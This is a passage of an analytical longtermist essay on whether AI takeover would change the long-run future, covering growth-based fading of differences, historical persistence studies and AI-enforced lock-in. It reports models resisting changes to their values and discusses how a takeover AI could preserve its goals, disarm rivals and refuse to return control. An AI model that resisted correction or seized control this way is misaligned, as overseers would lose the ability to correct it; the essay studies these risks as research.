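Tarsney, Thorstad and Schwitzgebel all express fading as a chance per year, per century or per million years that an effect disappears. In the discussion of Barnett's January 2026 post, Grilo thinks our uncertainty about a future date depends on how much the world changes before then, not on how many years pass.

As a first approximation, Grilo assumes that the horizon of predictability (how far ahead we can foresee anything useful about a topic) is inversely proportional to the annual growth rate of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. If growth became ten times as fast, a horizon of a few decades would shrink to a few years.

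Suppose we can foresee the effects of some policy for 30 years when the world economy grows at 3% a year. At 30% a year, the horizon would be 3 years. If growth is continuous, output rises by the same factor in both cases:

e^(0.03 × 30) = e^(0.3 × 3) = e^0.9 ≈ 2.5

On these numbers, foresight runs out when the economy has grown to about two and a half times its size, however long that takes. In a farming society growing at 0.1% a year, that is 900 years. This seems roughly right for some topics, since a medieval peasant could have guessed what work his great-grandchildren would do much better than a parent could today.

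If AI makes the economy grow at 30% a year, Grilo's rule gives us only a few years of foresight, whether humans or AI systems are in charge. But the rule also implies that foresight lengthens as growth slows, and would reach 900,000 years if growth fell to 0.0001% a year. Most of the difficulty is therefore in seeing past the period of rapid change, and the billions of quiet years that might follow add very little to it.

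### A formula for fading

Grilo's rule concerns what we can foresee, but the difference between the human-guided future and the AI future might itself shrink with change. The following formula is only an illustration, and neither Grilo nor Barnett proposed it:

D = D₀ × e^(−kS)

D₀ is the initial difference, as a share of the value of the human-guided future, and D is the difference that remains. S is the natural logarithm of the factor by which output has risen. The constant k sets how quickly growth shrinks the difference. If k is 1, each doubling of output halves the difference. If k is 0.1, each doubling removes about 7% of what remains.

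Output could rise a great deal. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶. A civilisation that captured all the light of 10¹³ Sun-like stars would have about 2 × 10²⁶ times as much power as we do. If it also produced 5,000 times as much per watt, its output would be 10³⁰ times ours, and S would be about 69.

In the table below, the AI civilisation is assumed to start nine-tenths as valuable as the human one. The last two columns give the value of the remaining gap over a billion years, first with Bostrom's biological population (10³⁰ lives in total) and then with his simulated minds (10⁴⁵).

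| k | Share of the difference left | Gap with 10³⁰ lives | Gap with 10⁴⁵ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 5 × 10²⁸ lives | 5 × 10⁴³ lives |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10²⁶ lives | 10⁴¹ lives |
| 1 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.1 lives | 10¹⁴ lives |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻³¹ lives | 10⁻¹⁶ lives |

If k is 0.1, a thousandth of the difference is left when growth ends, and that part is permanent because S no longer rises. Over a billion years, it is worth as much as the whole difference over a million years. If k is 1, almost nothing is left, and what is left matters only if the future population is enormous.

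Fading by the calendar gives a very different answer, even at the same initial speed. With k at 0.1 and growth at 3% a year, the difference shrinks by 0.3% a year, more than twenty times the highest rate at which Tarsney's $1 million gift is worthwhile. If it went on shrinking at that rate, less than one part in ten trillion would be left after 10,000 years. But steady 3% growth would multiply output by 10³⁰ in only about 2,300 years, and the fading would then stop at a thousandth. (Real growth would have to slow down much earlier, because light takes roughly a hundred million years to cross the supercluster.)

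Everything therefore depends on k, and on whether change really is what erases differences. History offers some evidence about both.

### Traditions in stable and unstable climates

Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, ask why some societies keep their traditions and others drop them. In their model, each person chooses between two actions, and which is better depends on which of two environments they are in. Traditionalists copy somebody from the previous generation, which takes no effort. Everyone else puts in the effort to work out the right action for themselves. Each generation has a chance Δ of a shock, after which the two environments are equally likely.

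Copying works well if the environment has stayed the same and somebody worked out the right action recently. It works badly if everyone copies, because nobody then notices when the environment changes. The population settles where both methods pay equally well, which happens when the share of traditionalists is

x = (c − Δ) / [c(1 − Δ)]

where c is the cost of learning divided by the payoff from acting correctly. If c is 0.5 and the chance of a shock is 10% per generation, 89% of people follow tradition. If the chance is 40%, only a third do, and at 50% or more nobody does.

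To test this idea, Giuliano and Nunn used records such as tree rings and ice cores to estimate the average temperature for each of the seventy 20-year generations between 500 and 1900. They measured how much these averages varied where people's ancestors lived, then compared this variation with how important people consider tradition today. Across 74 countries, after adjusting for present income, distance from the equator and the complexity of ancestral societies, one standard deviation more variation was associated with people rating tradition 0.36 standard deviations less important.

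Among people of different ancestry in the same country, the figure was only 0.05. Some of the drop comes from the units, since individuals' answers vary far more than national averages do. In points on the survey's six-point scale, the association falls from 0.20 to 0.08, which is still a large drop and suggests that other differences between countries explain part of the national pattern.

Giuliano and Nunn also looked at whether particular customs lasted. On average, a country whose female employment rate was 10 percentage points higher than a similar country's in 1970 had a rate 3.3 points higher in 2012. Their model implies that 6.6 of the 10 points would remain for the country with the most stable ancestral climate, and none for the country with the least stable one. Polygamy and cousin marriage also persisted less where ancestral climates had varied more.

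These results fit Grilo's view in one respect. All the countries lived through the same 42 years, so elapsed time can't explain why some changed more than others. But Giuliano and Nunn measured change in the distant past, which may have taught people to rely less on tradition, while Grilo's claim is about change that happens as an effect fades. Giuliano and Nunn also cite a result from Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth that is closer to Grilo's claim. Anti-Semitic attitudes in German towns persisted over 600 years, but less so in towns with more dynamic economies or more foreign trade.

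The evidence from individuals is disputed. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in a replication also called *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found 26 mismatches between the methods the original article described and those it used. For example, the data on Indigenous Americans counted children under five as not speaking an Indigenous language at home, although the 1990 and 2000 censuses hadn't asked what language they spoke. They could correct 14 of the mismatches, and once they had, 9 of the 17 main estimates they checked were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

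In *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (2024), a reply to an earlier version of the replication, Giuliano and Nunn stand by their conclusions. They concede that some of their wording was imprecise and that a sample of married people included about 1,000 unmarried couples, but report that removing these couples hardly changes the estimates. They object most strongly to a proposal to drop everyone without a metropolitan area code, because this would remove the rural United States. When they tried it, several estimates for Indigenous languages became much weaker, and one sample shrank from 35,403 people to 9,569.

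The result weakens when the sample changes, so it deserves less confidence than the original article suggested, although Giuliano and Nunn are right that a study of tradition should include rural people, especially when it concerns Indigenous Americans. The replication did not re-examine the cross-country comparisons, including the figures for female employment. A different objection applies to those comparisons and to much of the research on historical persistence.

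### Slave trades, ploughs and spatial noise

Two of the best-known studies in this field claim that differences lasted through major economic change. Nunn (2008) used shipping records and documents listing enslaved people's ethnic origins to estimate how many were taken from each African country between 1400 and 1900. He found that countries that had lost more people, relative to their size, had lower incomes in 2000. For an average country, slave exports one standard deviation lower were associated with roughly 50% higher income.

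Nunn found evidence against the idea that slave traders went to places that were already poor. The areas that lost the most people had been among the more densely populated and developed parts of Africa. He also used each country's distance from the overseas slave markets to isolate differences in slave exports that were unrelated to its earlier prosperity.

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that women did less of the field work in societies that farmed with ploughs than in those that farmed with hoes, because ploughs require a lot of upper-body strength. They found that women's employment in 2000 was about 15 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors had used ploughs than in similar countries where no one's had. Hardly anyone in these countries now ploughs for a living, so the custom seems to have outlasted its cause. They found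 a similar pattern among the children of immigrants to the United States.

The economist Morgan Kelly doubts that studies of this kind can support such confident conclusions. He set out his criticism in 2019, and *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) develops it. The main point is that neighbouring places resemble each other. If a researcher compares a hundred towns, and the ten in each valley are nearly identical, she has closer to ten observations than a hundred. Broad geographical trends make this worse. Many things in Italy vary from north to south, so any two of them will probably be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other.

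To show how misleading this can be, Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two variables independently, but gave neighbouring towns similar values of each. A t-statistic above 2 (an estimate more than twice its standard error) should turn up by chance about 5% of the time. With a standard method that ignores the resemblance between neighbours, it turned up in 38% of simulations, and 8% gave a t-statistic above 4.

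Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies. Simple controls for geographical trends made 11 of the results statistically insignificant. With a fuller correction, only 2 remained significant at the 5% level and 2 more at the 10% level. In two-thirds of the studies, the effect had the opposite sign in at least one region.

Supporters of this research can answer that the best studies don't only compare places. Children of immigrants who grow up in the same American city share its climate, laws and job market, so those things can't explain why the daughters of people from plough societies work less. This responds well to worries about the effects of where people live now, but it is a weaker answer to Conley and Kelly, because the countries the parents came from still resemble their neighbours. Nunn's distances to slave markets have a similar weakness,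 since neighbouring places are also at similar distances from those markets.

Conley and Kelly don't claim to have disproved any particular study. A correction that makes an estimate less precise may leave a true effect undetected, and they think we can't tell from the available data whether the legacies of history are overwhelming or trivial. So for Grilo's purposes, we can't use these studies to show that k is small. Published work may also exaggerate persistence, because economists have more to gain from publishing a lasting effect, such as medieval ploughs still affecting women's jobs, than from writing up a medieval difference that has vanished.

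### The Industrial Revolution

The world economy is more than a hundred times larger than it was in 1700. At most 1% of any difference that predates industrialisation would remain if k were 1, and at most 63% if k were 0.1. Some familiar differences between societies have survived, some have disappeared, and at least one has grown.

| Earlier difference | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Most Europeans were Christian and most people in the Middle East were Muslim | Still visible, though many Europeans have stopped practising |
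| Vegetarianism was much more common in India than in China | Survived |
| Most Russian peasants were serfs, while British farm workers were legally free | Disappeared |
| French couples began to have fewer children about a century before most other Europeans | Disappeared |
| Britain was more industrialised than Germany | Disappeared, though much of the world now learns English |
| Western Europe was richer than Africa | Widened, by Angus Maddison's estimates, from about three to one in 1820 to about thirteen to one in 2000 |

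No single value of k fits all of these, and for incomes it would have to be negative. Differences in religion and diet seem to have lasted better than differences in work and family size, perhaps because industrial economies reward particular kinds of work but can function with many religions. Some of the lasting differences matter morally. If animals' lives count, it matters a great deal whether a billion people eat meat, and India and China have differed in this for many centuries.

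Barnett uses the Industrial Revolution to argue against caution. He sees no reason to think humanity would have been better off in the long run if Britain had industrialised more slowly, under extensive controls. The German case gives him some support, because Britain's head start of several decades made little difference to how rich the two countries are now. But this evidence is about the timing of a transition, and a takeover would also change who directs what comes after it. The European conquest of the Americas would be a better comparison, and its effects on language and religion there have lasted five centuries so far.

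### Forecasts over decades

Studies of persistence start from differences we already know about. To find out whether anyone could have predicted them, we need forecasts recorded beforehand, and few researchers have collected forecasts that cover more than a few years.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. To give the forecasters a fair chance, they chose two things that seldom change: which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no advantage in predicting border changes, even over shorter periods. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons.

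This offers some encouragement for long-range forecasting, but forecasters can score well on a variable that rarely changes by predicting no change, and that doesn't help with an event as disruptive as a takeover. The results also suggest that growth in world output isn't the only limit on foresight, because output growth was the same for both subjects. Grilo's rule can allow for this if each topic starts with its own horizon, as he seems to intend.

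Other forecasts fit the rule less well. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. A panel of experts later assembled by Richard Albright considered fewer than half of the predictions both correct and on time. But in computing and communications, where technology had changed fastest, the figure was about 80%. Computing power had grown rapidly but very steadily, so people who extended the trend made good forecasts.

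In another example, the United Nations projected in the late 1950s that 6.3 billion people would be alive in 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. The world economy grew roughly fivefold in the meantime, well beyond the factor of two and a half in the earlier example. Foresight evidently depends on how regular a change is as well as how large it is. However, a civilisation's values have no equivalent of a birth rate that we could project forwards.

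The economists David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt have examined the prospects for forecasting the far future. Such forecasts have to be extrapolated from much shorter periods, because nobody has kept a scored record of forecasts for even two centuries. The world economy roughly doubled over the longest period that Tetlock and colleagues studied, so S was about 0.75, around 1% of the 69 that separates us from the largest economy imagined above.

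People who can keep adjusting their choices may not need long-range forecasts. In *Prediction*, a theoretical paper, Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen model someone who keeps adjusting to a changing environment. They find that predicting the short run can be much more valuable than predicting the long run, even when adjustment is costly and the person cares a lot about the future. For instance, a farmer who can replant every spring needs to know next summer's weather more than the climate in thirty years. But people who lose control of the world to AI systems can't adjust afterward. Takeover is therefore one of the choices for which long-range foresight would be most useful, but if Grilo is right, we would have very little of it at the time.

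### From centuries to cosmic time

Output is an imperfect measure of change. If a society sent identical colonies to a thousand planets, its output would rise a thousandfold while its way of life stayed the same. Suppose that spreading to 10¹³ stars just copies the existing society, and only the remaining 10¹⁷-fold growth changes it. With k at 0.1, about 2% of the initial difference would then survive, instead of 0.1%.

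Societies can also change without growing. Between 300 and 400, the Roman Empire went from persecuting Christians to banning pagan sacrifices, with little if any economic growth. Giuliano and Nunn mention a seventeenth-century Puritan colony on Providence Island, near Nicaragua, that abandoned its traditional values and took up slavery and privateering. Growth might end with technological maturity, but the fading would stop only if this kind of change ended too. If k were 0.1 and the last thousandth of the difference then shrank by one part in a million each year, that remainder would add up to only about 1,000 years of the full difference.

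Historical comparisons may also exaggerate how fast the human and AI futures would become similar. Germany caught up with Britain partly by hiring British engineers and copying British machines, and Russia's rulers freed the serfs partly because they had lost a war to more modern powers. The human-guided future and the AI future can't influence each other, because only one will happen. They could become similar only if each independently developed in the same direction.

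Even with perfect data on the past few centuries, we couldn't know what k will be over a much longer period. Between 1970 and 2012, world output rose by a factor of a little under four, so S was about 1.3, and on average 33% of the difference in female employment rates between similar countries remained. Errors in the 1970 figures would make the difference appear to have faded more than it did. If a single value of k explains the decline, it is about 0.85. At that value, about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ of the difference would be left after output had grown by a factor of 10³⁰.

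Suppose instead that nine-tenths of the difference fades with k at 1 and one-tenth never fades. By 2012, 35% would remain, almost the same as Giuliano and Nunn observed. But after growth by a factor of 10³⁰, a tenth would be left, more than 10²⁴ times as much as in the first case. How much of a difference remains over cosmic time therefore depends on its most durable part, and two or three doublings of output are far too few to show whether any part is this durable.

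## How AI could make early outcomes permanent

Part of the difference between the human-guided future and the AI future can last forever only if something preserves it. Few human institutions have lasted even a thousand years, but AI might make it possible to build institutions that last for millions or billions of years.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that AI could make early outcomes permanent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means here AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is groups of settlers leaving for the stars in so many directions that nobody can ever coordinate them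 again.

Under this definition, a condition can be locked in even if someone is able to change it. For example, a ruler who could free his subjects tomorrow, but almost certainly never will, has locked in their condition. Toby Ord instead uses the term when key features of a civilisation are almost impossible to change, which raises the question of who must be unable to change them. *What is lock-in?* reports an earlier, narrower definition from Riedel, under which values are locked in when a single AGI makes the world's highest-level decisions and its values never change.

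In his Forethought essay, MacAskill looks for effects that are avoidable, lasting and foreseeable. Lock-in would make an effect last, but knowing that an effect would last isn't enough to judge whether it would be good or bad.

### An AI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill imagines that one country or alliance dominates the world after the invention of AGI and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could proceed in four steps:

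1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have upholding it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means of enforcement. It might run the country itself, or all military and police robots might obey the constitution, bring unclear cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building disloyal forces.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time, and have it check whether the AIs doing the enforcing still have the same goals after everything they have learned.

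MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. If a dispute arose in the year 50,000 about whether a person with a million digital copies gets a million votes, the original AGI could settle it.

Two rival countries could use the method to bind themselves to a treaty, even if neither were dominant, provided each could inspect the other's AI systems closely enough to confirm that the systems would obey it. An AI that had taken over could also use the method to preserve its own goals, and it would already control the means of enforcement.

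Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, yet it "consistently rots". The software example is weaker than it sounds, because an old program usually fails when the machines and programs around it have changed, even though the file itself may be intact. Storing a goal is therefore a separate problem from applying it in a changing world, and a much easier one.

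### Storing a goal for a billion years

Digital information can last far longer than the hardware that holds it, because copies can correct one another. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every bit, each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in a year, and once a year the computer resets all three to the majority value. An error survives only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about

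3 × (10⁻³)² = 3 × 10⁻⁶

With 21 copies, at least 11 must flip together, and the probability falls to about 4 × 10⁻²⁸. A mind of 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) could then last a billion years with about a 1 in 2,800 chance of a single wrong bit. Better codes achieve the same reliability with much less duplication. Computation can also be protected with a modest increase in steps. Finnveden and colleagues cite results in which a calculation of w steps needs about w log w steps once error correction is included.

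This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but a fire in the building would destroy all 21 copies at once. The institution would therefore have to spread its copies across the Earth, and eventually across several star systems. Ord puts the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because the worst asteroid impact of the past 100 million years affected the rest of the planet mainly through the atmosphere, and machines running on nuclear power could wait until the air cleared.

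### Goals that drift as a system learns

Error correction can't prevent changes in an AGI's goals that come from processing information correctly. An AGI has to keep learning in order to run anything, and its goals may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 post by MacAskill and Assadi, argues that new experiences could shift the meaning of the concepts in which an AGI's goals are expressed. Even the supposedly fixed values of a population of AGIs might then drift far over millions of years.

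Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies for this. The institution could restart the original AGI for each important decision and tell it only what it needed to know. It could give many copies the facts in different orders and let them debate. Freshly reset systems could supervise experienced ones.

Such remedies work best against random drift. If 101 copies each have an independent 10% chance of drifting, the chance that a majority drifts is less than one in 10²³. But if a single clever argument would corrupt any copy that heard it, all 101 might vote the wrong way. The institution could refuse to consider arguments of that kind or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technological progress. That would make the institution very stable, but it would also prevent it from discovering that its goals were mistaken.

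The same commenter points out that rational agents sometimes act at random, which could eventually let a world escape from lock-in. This seems a smaller problem, because an agent can randomize some decisions without randomizing the ones that maintain lock-in. A bank, for example, can choose which accounts to audit at random and still lock the vault every night.

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and about defence against rivals are solid, but are less sure about drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't rule out every source of change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They claim only that this is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would do it. Karnofsky (2021) had admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his own case for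 lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy", and their work fills that gap.

### What brought earlier regimes to an end

If AI would remove the things that brought down past regimes, those regimes are poor evidence about how long future ones would last. Finnveden and colleagues describe four sources of instability but don't discuss what would happen to them after a takeover, so the last column below adds that.

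| Source of change | Past example | Human-guided future | Future after AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | Communist policy changed when Soviet and Chinese leaders died | Continues unless people cure ageing or upload their minds | Ends at once, because software doesn't age |
| Disloyal soldiers and officials | Military coups | Ends if loyal AI systems replace them | Ends if the AI can trust its copies and successors |
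| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Ends when there is little left to invent | Ends when there is little left to invent |
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | Ends with a world government or secure borders | Ends if one AI rules, or if several can defend themselves |

Immortality alone may prolong dictatorships less than people expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most lose power in other ways first. MacAskill therefore imagines an immortal Stalin who also fills the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. But people partly want things for themselves, so each copy might prefer to be the Stalin in charge. An AI whose goals didn't refer to itself wouldn't have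 this source of conflict with its copies.

Rulers could also choose the next generation's preferences. Most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could ensure that new citizens were loyal, and would then have no need to spy on them. The same technology could make values permanent in a free society without anyone intending it. If slave owners in 1750 could have fixed their grandchildren's opinions, abolition might have come much later or not at all. After a takeover, the AI systems in control would choose the preferences of new minds, and if they lacked kindness, all their successors might lack it too.

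Rulers may change their minds, and self-modification is the most direct way to prevent this. In MacAskill's example, a religious zealot makes himself permanently certain of his faith. Someone might also make himself want to obey a particular teacher and want to keep that desire. An AI that could edit its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) could make such changes more easily than a person could, but neither has to make them. A dictator might reflect for a century and then give up power, and MacAskill accepts that a dictatorship doesn't settle the future for certain. He thinks extensive reflection is less likely under a dictatorship, because a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees.

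### Technological maturity and concentrated power

Technological maturity is the point at which a civilisation has discovered nearly every useful technology. After that, no invention can upset the balance of power the way guns and printing presses once did. MacAskill also expects a mature civilisation to predict and manage droughts, diseases and its own mistakes far better than we can.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, points out that new technology has often overturned earlier arrangements, and that advanced AI will bring an unusual amount of new technology in a short time. This is compatible with MacAskill's claim, because the stability he describes comes after maturity, when the upheaval is over. Anyone who wants to rule for a billion years would first have to survive the transition. On the previous section's figures, most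 of the growth, and so most of the fading, would happen during that transition.

A power that is dominant enough might be safe even before maturity. If one coalition already controls vast numbers of loyal AI systems, Finnveden and colleagues find it implausible that any invention would let a previously powerless group defeat it. The coalition could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Running one such system day and night for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade, and even at the slowest of those rates the annual cost would fall to about $20 trillion after two decades. Much less surveillance might be enough, since the main dangers would be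 weapons of mass destruction and rebels who left for space.

MacAskill expects an AI-driven surge in technology to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, because a small lead would grow quickly. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether natural selection would determine the outcome if several immortal powers survived instead. That depends partly on whether they could conquer one another.

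### Star systems that are easier to defend than to seize

Defenders might have a permanent advantage in wars between stars, whereas castles and trenches gave them an advantage only until attackers developed better weapons. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi give several reasons. An attacker has to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets from light years away. The defender can surround itself with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy everything worth capturing.

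If defenders always win, whoever first holds a star system can keep it, so the method of allocation matters enormously. "Finders keepers" favours whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction favours whoever is richest. Owners could trade systems later, but they would start from what the first allocation gave them.

Hutchinson doubts that the first settlers would keep their lead, because faster ships might overtake them. This could happen over long distances. A ship travelling at half the speed of light takes 200,000 years to cover 100,000 light years, and one travelling at 99% of light speed would arrive first even if it left 98,000 years later. But if the first ships travel at 99% of light speed, ships at 99.9% can overtake them over the same distance only if they leave within about 900 years. MacAskill thinks the Sun's energy output over a few minutes or hours could send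 small craft at close to light speed to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so early settlers might not have to rely on slow ships for long.

These defences would protect an AI civilisation as well as a human one. If AI took over before settlement began, it could claim all the reachable stars. If it took over Earth after people had settled a thousand other star systems, people might keep those systems. But dust clouds and distance would not protect settlers from AI already inside their star system, and settlers would almost certainly bring AI with them. If all the settlements ran on the same faulty model, each could lose control to its own AI.

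### How temporary power becomes permanent

A regime could last a billion years without having the technology to do so at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks a government might be able to reach it before any of the mechanisms for permanent lock-in exist. The US Founding Fathers might even have reached it unknowingly, if America builds superintelligence first and AI systems then enforce liberal institutions.

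Whether such a regime would last depends on how its risk of losing power changes over time. The table compares three hypothetical cases, each with a 10% chance of losing power in the first 10 years.

| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting about 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 1 in 10⁴⁶ | Effectively 0 |
| 10% in every term, with each term twice as long as the last | 35% | 6% |
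| Terms double, and the risk per term halves | 81% | 81% |

In the second case the regime never becomes safe, because every term is as dangerous as the first. It still has a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, since it needs to survive only 27 terms. That chance is much higher than Schwitzgebel's pessimism about unbroken chains of events would suggest, and it doesn't require anyone to design a perfect institution in advance. But nothing guarantees that each term will be twice as long as the last. A government could spend its first 10 years on surveillance and then fall to a split among its own leaders.

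Escape velocity could help people who kept control through the first dangerous decade make the next one safer, but it could also help AI systems use a temporary advantage to disarm everyone else. MacAskill thinks many people would more likely than not survive if AI disempowered humanity. Even so, their chance of recovering control would probably shrink each year.

### Whether an AI that took over would keep its goals

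Finnveden and colleagues assume somebody has learned how to give an AI the goals they want. They think that if nobody does, misaligned AI systems will probably rule the world, but they don't discuss whether those systems could build stable institutions of their own.

An AI that took over would have a strong motive to pass its goals on to its successors, since a successor that shares its goals is more likely to achieve them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, though only in answers to hypothetical questions. An AI could also copy itself exactly, which human rulers cannot do.

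Building an improved successor would be harder for the AI than copying itself. If it took over because its makers couldn't control what training produced, it might face the same problem when it trained a successor. Unlike its makers, it would have no competitor to hurry it, so it could spend centuries testing each new design, or settle for copies of itself if the risk seemed too great. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI of roughly human ability would be enough to keep an institution stable, so refusing to build anything smarter might work.

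Exact copying would also preserve any confusion in the original, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's tendency to rank an AI's values above a human life mainly when writing school essays. If a model like that ruled the galaxy and consulted its stored original about a hard case, the answer would depend on how it framed the question. A vote among many copies would give one answer, but whoever chose the contexts in which the copies were asked would largely determine it. The policy that became permanent might then depend more on how a question happened to be framed early on than on anything the AI wanted when it took over.

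Several AI systems might also take over together. They could divide the stars among themselves or agree to a binding treaty, but they would need to trust or inspect one another. If they failed to do so, competition might change all of them.

If an AI's goals stayed stable after a takeover, the difference the takeover made to the future's value would last, whether the goals were good or bad. An AI that never stopped pursuing paperclips, for example, would keep the universe worthless. An AI whose goals drifted might come to care about others, or might lose the concern for them that it had learned in training.

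### Whether preventing takeover secures human control

Surviving one dangerous period doesn't make human control permanent. In the probability models above, control lasted only if people had some chance of securing it, and the best-developed proposal for securing it is to have an AI enforce a constitution. This proposal is also extremely dangerous, because the second of MacAskill's steps puts an AI in charge of the army and the police. If its builders had made a serious mistake in the first step, the second would cause an AI takeover.

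Suppose people have an 80% chance of getting the AI's goals right if they go ahead now, and will lose control forever if they fail. If another century of research would raise that chance to 95%, and the risk of some other takeover during that century is 1%, waiting gives them a 94% chance of keeping control (0.99 × 0.95). If the risk during that century is 20%, waiting gives them only a 76% chance, and they would do better to go ahead now. The case for delay therefore depends on both how much people would learn and how dangerous the world would be in the meantime.

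Strong protection could also make the human-guided future worse. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an authoritarian world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but permanently lowers the value of civilisation by 5%. The same trade-off applies to AI takeover. If the human-guided future is worth 100 and the AI future 40, a 10% risk of takeover reduces the expected value to 94, so a government that removed the risk and left a future worth 95 would be slightly better than no government. If the risk were 5%, the expected value without the government would be 97, and accepting the risk would be better.

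People might also give up control voluntarily. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, MacAskill says he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems as they come to trust them, often without strong views about what the systems should do. A handful of AI companies currently shape how the systems act when people leave choices to them. This wouldn't be a takeover while people were happy with it. But if their grandchildren wanted the decisions back and the AI systems refused, humans would have lost control, and preventing an earlier takeover would only have delayed the loss.

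People who expect the risk of extinction to fall for good usually cite space settlement as the reason. In the discussion of Hutchinson's post, Ben Millwood argues that settlement might give ideas and social structures the same chance of lasting as the species. It would be odd to assume that settling space would make human survival permanent but that nothing else about the settlers would last.

A human constitution might fix only the rule that people can always vote to change the other rules, including the rule about who governs. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made in a few ways that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. People could then still choose to hand over to AI successors later. Hanson worries that any central power strong enough to protect such an arrangement could instead make its own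 values permanent. His worry has some force, because an AI that protected people's right to change their minds would need nearly the same powers as one that took that right away.

### How much this century could settle

MacAskill estimates that events this century will cut the expected variance in the future's value by about a third. Suppose, for example, that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance is 50², or 2,500. If events by 2100 move the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%, the remaining variance is about 1,660, roughly a third less. The century would then have mattered a great deal, but even the worse position would leave about a one-in-five chance of the good outcome.

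A takeover could do great damage even if, as MacAskill thinks, most of the reduction comes from causes other than extinction and takeover. Suppose takeover has a 10% chance of happening and would leave a future worth nothing. For the overall average to be 50, human-guided futures must be worth about 56 on average. Whether takeover happens then accounts for 11% of the variance, only a third of MacAskill's one-third estimate, even though the value difference is as large as H itself. In this example, takeover contributes so little because it is unlikely and human-guided futures vary so much.

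MacAskill doesn't show a calculation behind the estimate, and critics in 2026 have focused more on its premises than on the number. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that our actions almost never have predictable effects over very long periods, though she thinks it may be a mistake to trust it about a world transformed by superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he sees a more than 50% chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He sees a less than 1% chance of one that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He accepts that the first figure would be lower for effects whose direction we can foresee, but doesn't say how much lower.

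Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on *Against Maxipok*, suspects that most lock-ins with predictable bad effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. If so, few permanent outcomes would be middling, and an AI takeover that locked in bad goals would probably lose nearly all of the future's potential value. MacAskill and Assadi expect more middling outcomes, partly because groups with different values may divide the stars among themselves.

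We also can't infer from a fall in variance which events to hope for. Immortality could preserve a tyrant's cruelty, or give people enough time to learn from their mistakes. Whether an AI takeover would make the future better or worse depends on how the goals the AI locked in would compare with those people would have chosen, and on whether either civilisation would have been free to keep its goals.

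## Reasons both futures might end up alike

An AI that locked in its goals would preserve whatever difference the takeover had made to the future's value. But the human-guided future and the AI future could end up alike, even without accidents or random drift. Competition might force both civilisations to live the same way, reflection might lead both to the same values, or both might achieve only a small fraction of what they could have.

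### Competition between settlers

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Most people would probably have rejected this outcome if anyone had been able to offer them the choice.

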